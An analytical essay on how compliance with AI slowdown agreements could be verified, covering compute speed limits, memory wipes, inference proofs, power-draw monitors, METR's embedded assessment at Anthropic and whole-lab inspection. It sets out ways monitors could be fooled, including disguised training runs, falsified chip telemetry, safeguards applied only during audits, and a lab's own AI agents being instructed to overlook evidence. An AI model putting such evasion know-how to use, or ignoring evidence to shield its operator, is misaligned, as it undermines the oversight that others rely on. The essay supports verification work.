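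Sharing a 10-gigabyte gradient takes 0.025 seconds at 400 gigabytes a second, 100 seconds over the ordinary cables, and 28 hours at the lowest limit. A conventional training run needs at least thousands of these exchanges, and at 28 hours each, a thousand would take more than three years.

A speed limit proves only how much data moved, and inspectors must trust that the racks have no other connection. The devices are simple, and Clymer believes that inspectors could install them securely with a year's notice. The lost uses are a bigger burden than the installation, since a rack with slow links can't take part in permitted training, serve a model too large for one rack or produce much video.

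The limit may also matter less than it appears from the 28-hour figure. Engineers who want to train across distant data centres have found ways to exchange gradients less often and to compress them. Clymer estimates that exchanging them less often cuts traffic by a factor of at least 1,000, and that compressing them cuts it by a factor of about 100. If these savings multiplied fully, the four-million-fold cut in speed would have the effect of only a 40-fold cut. Covert reinforcement learning would need even less traffic. A lab could use a model made of separate 3-gigabyte parts, each of which would take about eight hours to load at 100 kilobytes a second.

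### Wiping memory

Regular memory wipes are meant to stop a lab from building up a forbidden model over those eight hours. To wipe the memory, inspectors send the chips a short starting number, from which the chips generate enough random-looking data to fill it. Generating the data takes a while, so a chip can reply quickly only if it has stored the data. The inspectors request randomly chosen pieces of the data from randomly chosen chips, time the replies and check them against their own copy. If the data fills nearly all the memory, there is no room for an undeclared model. The lab then reloads the approved model and resumes work.

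The check has to be extremely thorough. A rack of 100 Nvidia B100 chips has 19,200 gigabytes of memory, and a one-gigabyte model would occupy only 0.005% of it. Inspectors would therefore need to know about every piece of memory in the rack, including any the manufacturer doesn't document. Clymer says wipes may be impractical for this reason, and he reports no prototype that meets his requirements.

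He would want a wipe every few minutes, which would heavily burden an honest lab. Loading a 400-gigabyte model at 100 megabytes a second takes more than an hour, so each rack would need a separate fast channel that accepts only approved models. Every wipe would also erase the conversations in progress, which the chips would then have to process again.

### Cryptographic proofs

A lab can also prove mathematically which model produced an answer. It publishes a commitment, which works like a hash of the model's parameters, and accompanies the answer with a proof that these parameters turned this prompt into this text. Anyone can check the proof without having the model. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the parameters. Inspectors have to trust the cryptography and its software implementation, but not the lab's chips.

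Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented such a system, FlashProve, in November and suggested that it could help verify limits on the pace of AI. FlashProve works on a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, and keeps the parameters secret. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, put its overhead at 70 to 95 times the cost of the inference.

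*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reduced this to 41–50 times for models of around 30 billion parameters. Proving a request of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one chip and cost about 6 cents. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal the parameters, so it suits only models that are already public. It also requires the lab to serve a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. In one test, this version's top-ranked next token matched the original's 86% of the time.

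Labs could feasibly prove a sample of their answers. If a lab proved one answer in 1,000, chosen by the inspectors after it had committed to all of them, it would need between 4% and 10% more computing. Other methods may need less. *Maverick* (2026) lets the recipient check the calculations with no extra work for the server. But all of these methods have the same weakness as the log, because a proof about one answer doesn't show what the other chips were doing.

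Proving that a training run followed its declared plan is much harder. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) gives a blueprint for doing so. Before the run, the lab commits to hashes of the model's design, the training data and the starting parameters. During the run, its chips hash some of their intermediate results, while network taps hash the traffic between servers. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the lab repeats them and proves that the results match the hashes. This could show how many FLOP the declared run used, which is the figure needed to check compliance with a compute cap.

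The blueprint estimates that the overhead would be 2% to 10%, mostly from forcing the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. It leaves thirteen problems open. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models such as Llama 4 Maverick, which use only part of the model for each token.

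### Monitoring inside and beside the chip

A chip could also report what software it is running. Some chips can already issue signed statements about this, and have a secure boot feature that lets them start only approved software. Baker and colleagues think that such features could eventually leave the smallest margin for error of any method. But inspectors would have to trust the chip's designer, the factory and every supplier, and the lab might have to replace older chips that aren't secure enough. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that designing, certifying and installing new chips for this purpose would take six to ten years.

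Existing chips record simpler measurements, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect training from nine of these measurements, taken once a second. Collecting them adds almost no overhead and reveals neither data nor parameters. But a lab that controls its own machines could falsify the measurements, and protecting against that would require new hardware.

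A cloud company is better placed to run this check because its tenants can't alter the readings. The cloud suppliers of OpenAI and Anthropic could do so now if their contracts allowed it. The check would be of little use for labs such as Google DeepMind and Meta's, because their parent companies own their chips.

An auditor can avoid trusting the chip by measuring its electricity supply from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and looked for the brief dip that accompanies each update. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried Scher and Thiergart's proposal to record what the permitted work looks like and flag everything else. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated using a single meter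 for a whole facility to look for the rhythm of large training runs.

| Source of the readings | Tested on | Undisguised training | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip's own counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | 9 chip types, up to 8 chips together | 98.2% accuracy across all workloads, some disguised | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Probe on a power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught in the hardest case, at least 98% with an added rule |
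| Probe and record of permitted work (Kimpson) | One H200, one small model | At least 99.9% of five-second windows | All 188 episodes hidden among inference, after a median of 3 seconds |
| Facility meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data | At least 96% of runs, from five minutes of data | As few as 27% of five-minute windows, but at least 87% of runs within a day |

False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from the table. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that weren't training. If an auditor used it once on each of 100,000 chips, 1,000 of which were secretly being used for training, it would flag about 990 chips correctly and 3,000 wrongly. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. But the chip was active for only half an hour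 of that time, so the rate in a busy data centre is unknown. An auditor would have to look for patterns across many chips, and nobody has tested that at scale.

Kimpson's method also depends on the lab running only permitted work while the auditor records it. If the lab secretly trains during the recording, the monitor may later fail to flag the same activity. The auditor would have to supervise the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training runs.

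Imperfect monitors can still slow cheating. Gargiulo and Kulp found that disguises cut training speed by 28% to 69%. In small experiments, the disguise that worked best against the simulated facility meter took 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. At that rate, a run that would take 100,000 chips 29 days would take 56 to 106 days, which gives the other labs more time to notice.

Power readings are a much worse measure of how much computing took place, because the energy used per operation varies with the type of arithmetic and the numbers involved. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated the maximum hidden work that a perfect power meter could not rule out. Based on measurements of Nvidia A100 chips, the maximum was 116% of the machine's declared capacity, which can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format.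 It fell to 5.9% when the auditor could also rerun the declared work under the same conditions and the agreement restricted how the lab ran its chips. Even so, 5.9% of a fleet of 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 16 months.

### One year or ten

Clymer argues that fairly simple measures could slow training for at least a year. He thinks it would be enough to account for more than 95% of the computing, wipe memory every few minutes, or cut the leak in recomputation below 0.01%. He guesses that labs would need at least a year to invent training methods that got around these measures, and governments could use that time to develop secure chips. He first called it an open question whether anyone could install the measures quickly, since no prototype had met his thresholds. He later added that installing them quickly seemed feasible, and that recomputation and proof of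 memory would probably work.

Baker and colleagues expect determined cheats to be able to get around both chip features and external devices until research makes substantial progress. They disagree with Clymer partly because Clymer wants to buy time, while they want states to be confident that a hostile government isn't cheating. Labs making an agreement among themselves could settle for less confidence, because a lab, unlike a government, can't order a chipmaker to build in a secret weakness.

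Clymer's figure of a year assumes that people invent the new training methods. He says it can't be relied on if AI can invent them quickly, and METR's estimate that capabilities are already advancing about twice as fast as before suggests that this may soon be the case. His measures also assume that the declared chips only serve customers. Under a compute cap or a speed limit, labs would still be training, which requires fast links and unwiped memory. They could serve customers and train models in separate buildings, with recomputation and slow links in the buildings that serve customers. In the training buildings, an auditor would have to rely on chip readings, power meters and human inspectors, because no cryptographic proof of a full frontier training run is ready.

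If an agreement restricts how a lab may use a finished model, telling training from inference isn't enough to check compliance. Scher and Thiergart expect a model to produce much the same chip activity whether it is answering questions about sport or about cybersecurity. Power meters and network taps would therefore not reveal that a lab had broken a 14-day wait by using its new model for research.

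## Checking safety practices and research limits inside a lab

Compliance with process standards and research limits leaves few traces outside the lab, so checking it usually means reading internal logs or questioning staff. A rival can't do either, a shared auditor needs the lab's consent, and only a government could force the lab to allow it.

### Why practices are harder to check than chips

Compliance with a process standard is harder to define than compliance with a compute cap, which is a number. Inspectors may miscount the chips, but both sides know what a correct count would mean. Under a process standard, a lab must do something well enough, and people can disagree about what is enough. The White House Accord, for example, calls for internal controls that monitor a model's alignment. A lab that runs one automated check a week could claim to have them, and so could a lab with a team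 reading alerts day and night.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside investigators produce evidence about how companies manage that risk, because nobody can write shared standards without that evidence.

A lab can also meet a rule's formal requirements without showing that its models are safe. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It would still have fully complied with a rule that only required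 labs to publish a risk report. Anthropic also cites its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, when explaining how it meets its voluntary commitments. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has procedures, but it is little help in judging whether a particular test would have caught a dangerous model.

Sometimes a lab doesn't know whether its own safeguard works. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content. If an inspector had asked about the safeguard during those months, Anthropic's staff would probably have given a sincere but wrong answer.

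Inspectors learn more about a safeguard by attacking it than by reading about it. METR and the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Inspectors therefore need to check each repair as well.

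### A rule kept only during tests

Volkswagen's emissions scandal is a well-documented case of a company meeting a standard only while regulators were measuring. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test, using clues such as how little the steering wheel moved. The software ran the pollution controls properly during a test but cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide carried the software.

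Official emissions tests missed Volkswagen's cheating for years because the cars' software was designed to pass them. Researchers at West Virginia University found a discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. They published their results in May 2014, but it took another 16 months to establish that the company had cheated. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and admitted the truth only in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models.

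A lab that knows when its auditor is coming could switch on all its monitoring just for the visit, or apply its full safeguards only to the copy of a model that the auditor tests. The auditor could instead visit unannounced, or check logs from days it picks afterwards. If a lab skipped its required monitoring on one day in ten, a random sample of 29 days would have a 95% chance of including at least one such day. The lab would have to hand over hashes of its logs every day, so that it couldn't rewrite them undetected once it knew which days the auditor had picked.

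A rival could test the safeguards on a lab's public products by itself. It can open an ordinary customer account and see whether the model refuses the requests it should. This wouldn't reveal anything about safeguards on models that only the lab's own staff use.

### Scores for past promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned eight commitments from 2023 into a detailed scoring scheme and graded the 16 companies that had signed them, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights (a model's parameters) from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

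A zero means that a company had published nothing that earned a point, though it may still have had security. These scores measure disclosure, which is reasonable to grade but a poor guide to secret defection. A lab that secretly stopped following a practice would leave its public description of the practice in place and keep the same score.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has a panel of experts grade companies for its AI Safety Index. The best overall grade in either 2025 edition was a C+. The panel also considers companies' answers to a questionnaire, the institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), which invites them to "showcase" their practices. The answers give the panel information it could not find in public, but the companies choose what to send, and the panel has no access to their systems.

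### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are meant to provide that access. The best available test of the idea is METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, although METR was measuring the speedup rather than looking for a breach.

METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the internal data it saw, which included:

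- measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, and the compute used for each kind of training
- benchmark scores of unreleased models
- Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work
- forecasts for a future model

METR's central estimate, which applies to well-specified tasks, is that the pace roughly doubled, but not everyone on the team shared this estimate. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast this score had risen before and after October 2025.

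| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for why the figure was lower when all developers were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

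METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, and the gap between 12 and 2 suggests that interviews alone would be a bad way to check a speed limit.

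Suppose an agreement had limited each lab to 1.5 times its earlier rate of progress. METR's central estimate would have put Anthropic well over the limit, but Anthropic could have cited an equally good analysis that gave 1.1. Under a limit of 2, nobody could have said with confidence whether Anthropic was complying. METR had far better information than any rival will have, so an enforceable limit would need either a much wider margin or a measure that both sides had fixed in advance, including the benchmarks and the method of fitting the trend.

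Inside access did let METR learn the dates on which unreleased models became available to most of Anthropic's employees. With those dates, METR could place the models on the same timeline as the public ones, which outsiders can't do. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate could explain the public models alone. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included. An evaluator enforcing a capability cap would need these dates, because a lab that exceeded the cap would presumably keep the model to itself.

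METR's access also had limits. Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. If an agreement had required labs to spend a fixed share of their compute on safety, the assessment couldn't have confirmed that Anthropic complied.

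METR also had some ties to Anthropic. It took no payment, but it used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. An evaluator that depends on a lab's goodwill for future access has a reason to soften its criticism.

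### A threshold between 1.97 and 2

On the day it published the assessment, METR also published a shorter *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic sets such thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy it wrote for itself. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the relevant threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI automating research is plausibly the cause.

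Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI had significantly sped up the company's research but had not doubled its pace. METR had also seen the private version, which expressed less certainty. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

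With an uncertainty of that size, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless, yet under a binding agreement it might determine whether a lab had to stop. The baseline matters as much as the measurement. "The fastest sustained rate" before AI helped is a different baseline from METR's, and METR warned that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could have inflated its own estimate. Anthropic has since told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version, believes it already has.

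None of this suggests that Anthropic cheated. But a lab that wanted to cheat could give the same public answer, and a rival couldn't tell cautious rounding from concealment. An outsider needed the private report to find out how close the judgment was. That outsider's view of the July models became public 113 days after 15 July, which is about how long the time horizon METR measures now takes to double.

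### What evaluators may publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

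Anthropic justified the redactions by saying the information could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. This defence is believable, but a lab with something to hide would naturally offer the same one, and a reader who sees only the redacted version can't tell whether it is honest.

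METR has raised fewer concerns about redactions in the past. METR (2025) found the redactions in an earlier Anthropic risk report justified on balance. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. METR may have had more concerns in November because evidence about the speed of research largely reveals how the research works, which is what competitors most want to know.

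The terms of the November assessment are easy to confuse with the narrower ones Anthropic announced on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under still older terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although METR published it five days after the announcement.

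| Arrangement | METR's access | What Anthropic may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, published 20 October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Any part of the review, or all of it |
| Assessment of research speed, published 5 November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews | Any non-public information |
| Employee-like access, announced 15 October | Six staff with office space, company equipment and internal tools | Certain sensitive findings |

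Anthropic could have blocked the whole misalignment review but removed nothing from it. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis under the October terms. It can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's announcement gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. Much of what Anthropic removed in November seems to fit that description, so the narrower terms might have led to a similar document.

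Rivals in an agreement need to know whether a lab has kept its promise, and an evaluator could tell them that without publishing how the lab trains its models. Public disclosure may therefore be the wrong goal for such an agreement. But without it, rivals would have to trust the evaluator's judgement, which Cotra wants to avoid. She argues that published evidence lets outside scientists judge the evaluators and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. She also describes private sharing between labs as very difficult in practice, for social and legal reasons.

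A government could compel disclosure of the redacted material. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, though he would accept the redactions if there were no other way to have the assessment.

### Limits on research

Some proposals would restrict research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) starts from the view that AI progress depends on compute, algorithms and data, so a lasting halt must deal with all three. Otherwise, better algorithms would gradually offset a compute cap.

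Research is very hard to detect from outside a lab because much of it needs few chips. MIRI cites a finding that about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed little compute, though the share depends on what counts as little. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 innovations behind the pre-training of Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute needed to develop each one. About half would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s at a time.

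Eight H100s draw about 10 kilowatts, roughly a thousandth of what a data centre had to draw for the satellite classifier to recognise it. A lab wouldn't need to hide them, because they would be a tiny fraction of its declared fleet. But after developing a method on a small scale, a lab would probably want larger trials before it risked an expensive training run, and those trials would show up in the logs of its main clusters. A research ban might therefore be easier to enforce against using a new method than against discovering it.

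The paper on research restrictions lists 28 possible ways to verify them but takes no position on what research to ban. The methods range from reviews of training code to search warrants, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence gathering. A shared auditor could review code with the lab's permission, while warrants and spying are for governments. The paper warns that some of the methods are not ready for use and others may turn out to be undesirable.

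Any ban must also separate forbidden research from permitted research, and the two can look alike. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety work, but it would also make the model more useful. An auditor reading the code would see what the experiment did but would still have to decide whether it was permitted.

### Whole-lab inspection

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026) proposed dealing with these problems by letting inspectors see almost everything. Under whole-lab inspection, the United States and China would send inspectors into each other's frontier AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access, could question employees, and could read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

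The inspectors would mostly use systems the companies already run. Labs keep logs of the jobs their staff submit, and most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, according to the article. Inspectors could have AI agents search these records for possible violations, then investigate the suspicious cases themselves. To enforce a limit on automated research, they would start with the jobs using the most compute, check what each was for, and monitor how much inference the lab used internally. To limit post-training (the later stages that refine a model), they would measure how much each stage improved the model and check which skills the training data targeted.

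The article concludes that a slowdown needs political will but no new technology. This is largely convincing for labs that everyone knows about. Someone who can read the logs and ask an engineer what a job was for can find out things that can't be learned from power meters or network taps, including whether the lab used its new model for research before a 14-day wait was over.

The claim is weaker where the lab controls the evidence. Existing logs were built to help the company manage its work, and an administrator may be able to alter or omit entries. Making the logs tamper-proof would take measures like the hashes and network taps meant for checking workloads, some of which don't exist yet. The article also suggests that inspectors might use the company's own AI agents to search its files, which seems unwise because a company willing to cheat could train or instruct those agents to overlook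 relevant evidence. Checking the largest jobs first would catch a forbidden training run, but probably not a small experiment on eight chips.

The article's method for finding secret sites relies on chipmakers' records, satellite images and electricity data, but these sources could still miss many of the chips sold before an agreement began.

As a precedent, the article cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads by hand. The side being inspected could cover its warheads, so the inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. An inspector reading a lab's code, however, would learn exactly how its systems worked.

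### Secrets as the price of assurance

AI Frontiers accepts that inspectors would learn trade secrets but argues that this would change little, because a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets anyway. Employees move between companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal messaging systems that many colleagues can read. Foreign governments can also bribe staff or break into computers.

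This argument is partly right, but it doesn't fully support the article's conclusion. If secrets leaked that freely, Anthropic would have gained nothing by redacting METR's evidence, and it evidently thought otherwise. Leaks are also slow and partial, whereas an inspector with access to the whole code repository could take the latest methods in full. The leading lab would lose the most, and its participation matters most. The problem is worse for private companies because competition law may forbid rivals from sharing this kind of information, so labs would almost certainly have to use a third party instead of the rival inspectors described in the article.

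Daley, drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, describes a more general conflict in which the access that reassures one side also exposes the other side's vulnerabilities. The conflict is worst where permitted and forbidden activities share a building. A missile silo is easy to recognise from a distance and has only one use, but a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to look closely and will see legitimate secrets while doing so. An AI lab's research department is much more like the fermenter.

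Daley thinks better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. A party that fears exposure restricts the data it provides. The other side is then less certain and demands more access, which increases the fear. Something similar happened on a small scale with METR's assessment, where redactions to protect secrets prompted a call for a subpoena.

Daley proposes a partial remedy he calls filterability. Monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the lab should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage of other information in six narrow tasks, but nobody has shown that this approach works for a whole agreement against a hostile state. It also suits some rules much better than others.

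| Rule | What an inspector must see | What rivals need to hear | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait of 14 days before research use | Completion date and usage logs | Yes or no | The lab's schedule |
| Required safety test | The test and its results | Whether the lab ran it properly | Weak points in the model's safeguards |
| Limit on the speed of progress | Scores and forecasts for unreleased models | A number and its margin of error | The lab's lead and its plans |
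| Ban on a type of research | Code and experiments | Whether forbidden work took place | The training methods themselves |

A waiting period is the easiest of these rules to check without exposing a lab's secrets. An evaluator inside the lab could compare two dates and tell the other members only whether the lab had complied. Evidence about a research ban is often in files that also contain the lab's secrets, so the lab would have to trust the inspector not to disclose or use them.

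Repeated inspection reports can leak information even if each one is a single word. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking reports may reveal how often a lab runs its experiments, and that better AI will be able to draw more from old data than anyone can today. A lab deciding whether to let inspectors in has to consider what its rivals might work out from the records years later.

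## Reading hiring, publications and model releases

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who had co-discovered the spontaneous fission of uranium two years earlier, noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to resume its own research. A lab whose rival refuses inspectors can likewise study the rival's papers, job advertisements and released models.

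The letter may have changed little. According to a 1995 review in The New York Review of Books, Soviet spies had also obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Stalin may never have seen the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

The silence had also begun before the United States had a bomb project of any size. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how the physicist Gregory Breit wrote to journal editors in June 1940, asking them to send papers on fission to his committee first. The committee let harmless papers through and held back the rest. Within weeks it had censored the whole field, with no government involvement. A Soviet reader who drew Flyorov's conclusion from much the same evidence at the end of 1940 would have been wrong. TIME reported the voluntary censorship and remarked that the *Physical Review*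 had shrunk from two issues a month to one.

A signal is evidence of a breach only if a cheating lab is more likely to produce it than an honest one. Most signals from labs' ordinary business could have an innocent cause that outsiders can't distinguish from a breach.

| Signal | What a breach would predict | Innocent cause that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Job adverts | Adverts for skills that declared work doesn't need, or for technicians where the lab has no declared site | Growth, staff turnover, plans the lab hasn't announced |
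| Staff moves | Specialists leave for a little-known subsidiary or contractor | Reorganisation, better pay, a new start-up |
| Disappearance from public work | Several experts in one method stop giving talks at about the same time | Product work, parental leave, stricter confidentiality |
| Silence in publications | Papers on a productive topic stop | Commercial secrecy, safety concerns, the agreement itself |
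| Release timing | A strong model appears sooner than declared work could have produced it | The lab finished the model before the agreement began |
| Prices | Prices fall because of undeclared chips, or rise because chips have gone to a secret project | Cheaper methods, newer chips, a price war, high demand |
| Benchmark scores | A jump well above the trend | Better methods, more computing per answer, tuning to the tests |

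### Why silence reveals less about AI labs

Before 1940 physicists published nearly everything, so a sudden stop was easy to notice. AI labs already withhold most of what a rival would want to know. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. A lab that began a forbidden training run today would therefore have few relevant papers to stop publishing.

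A change within one lab is more informative than the overall level. If a group that regularly published on training across distant data centres stopped publishing while its colleagues continued, a rival would have reason to ask why. The group might have found something profitable, or something it thought too dangerous to share. Weart gives an example of the second, in which Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson kept secret their finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got their own measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

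An agreement may even require labs to withhold research. In Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme, a lab whose model fails a safety test publishes no related research, so a compliant lab could look just like one that was secretly defecting. A careful defector would also keep publishing harmless papers, as the physicists did.

### Job adverts and key researchers

Job adverts may be the earliest of these signals, because a company usually recruits before a site opens. If a lab advertised for night-shift technicians in a town where it had declared no site, a rival could check local building permits and buy satellite images. But Anthropic is now arranging its own data centres through partners, so adverts for technicians in unexpected places may soon be normal. Adverts for pre-training engineers would look odd during a pause on pre-training. A lab that wanted to hide either kind of hiring could recruit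 through a contractor or transfer existing staff.

Tracking people may work better than tracking job adverts, because few people have the necessary skills. A MIRI researcher estimates in a post that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and cites a common belief that only some hundreds of them are critical. His own uncertain gut estimate is that without the top 500, frontier algorithms would progress at perhaps 33% of the current rate. If that's right, a secret project would be much slower without some of those 500.

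A tracker would list the 500 and regularly check each person's employer, talks, papers and public code. At an hour per person per month, this would take about three full-time analysts, and tracking all 5,000 would take about 30. A rival lab could easily afford either, and a shared auditor could do the work for all the members.

The results would be hard to interpret. If 5% of the 500 researchers drop out of public view each year for ordinary reasons, that is 25 people, so a secret team of 25 would only double the total. The team would stand out more if the tracker counted each lab separately. If five labs each employed 100 of these researchers, about five would normally drop out of view at each lab, and a secret team at one lab would raise its count to about 30, which would be easy to notice.

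However, a researcher at a frontier lab can secretly start work on a forbidden model without disappearing, and can keep the same desk and job title. Someone has to ask employees what they are working on. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests regular interviews with employees, which a shared auditor could hold if the lab agreed. The focus on a few hundred people also assumes that people do the research. The MIRI researcher expected verification to become harder once AI systems drove progress, and METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this is starting to happen.

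Tracking also raises privacy concerns. Wasil and colleagues accept that intrusive methods, especially on-site inspections, can do this. Watching named individuals seems worse in one respect, because none is suspected of anything. A researcher who stops giving talks may be ill or caring for a child, and has no duty to explain this to a competitor. The list would also be useful to recruiters and foreign spies.

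MIRI's researcher thinks governments would accept fairly invasive checks if they shared his view of the risks. His argument might justify close monitoring under a treaty meant to prevent human extinction, but it's a poor justification for watching people's lives to enforce a 14-day wait. Labs could agree to limit the tracker to public professional records and have an auditor report only unusual clusters. They should leave travel and payroll records to governments, which would need legal grounds to demand them.

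### What a five-point jump can show

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5.2, a score of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous high was 169. Epoch AI had found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the jump was worth about four months of progress:

5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months

If the old record had stood for four months, the new one would have been exactly on trend.

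The scores are also uncertain. For the leading models of mid-2026, Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend about three points either way. If the same is true of these two scores, and their errors are independent, the 90% interval for the gap runs from 0.8 to 9.2 points, or from three weeks to eight months of progress. The interval may be narrower, because the models took many of the same tests and some errors would cancel out.

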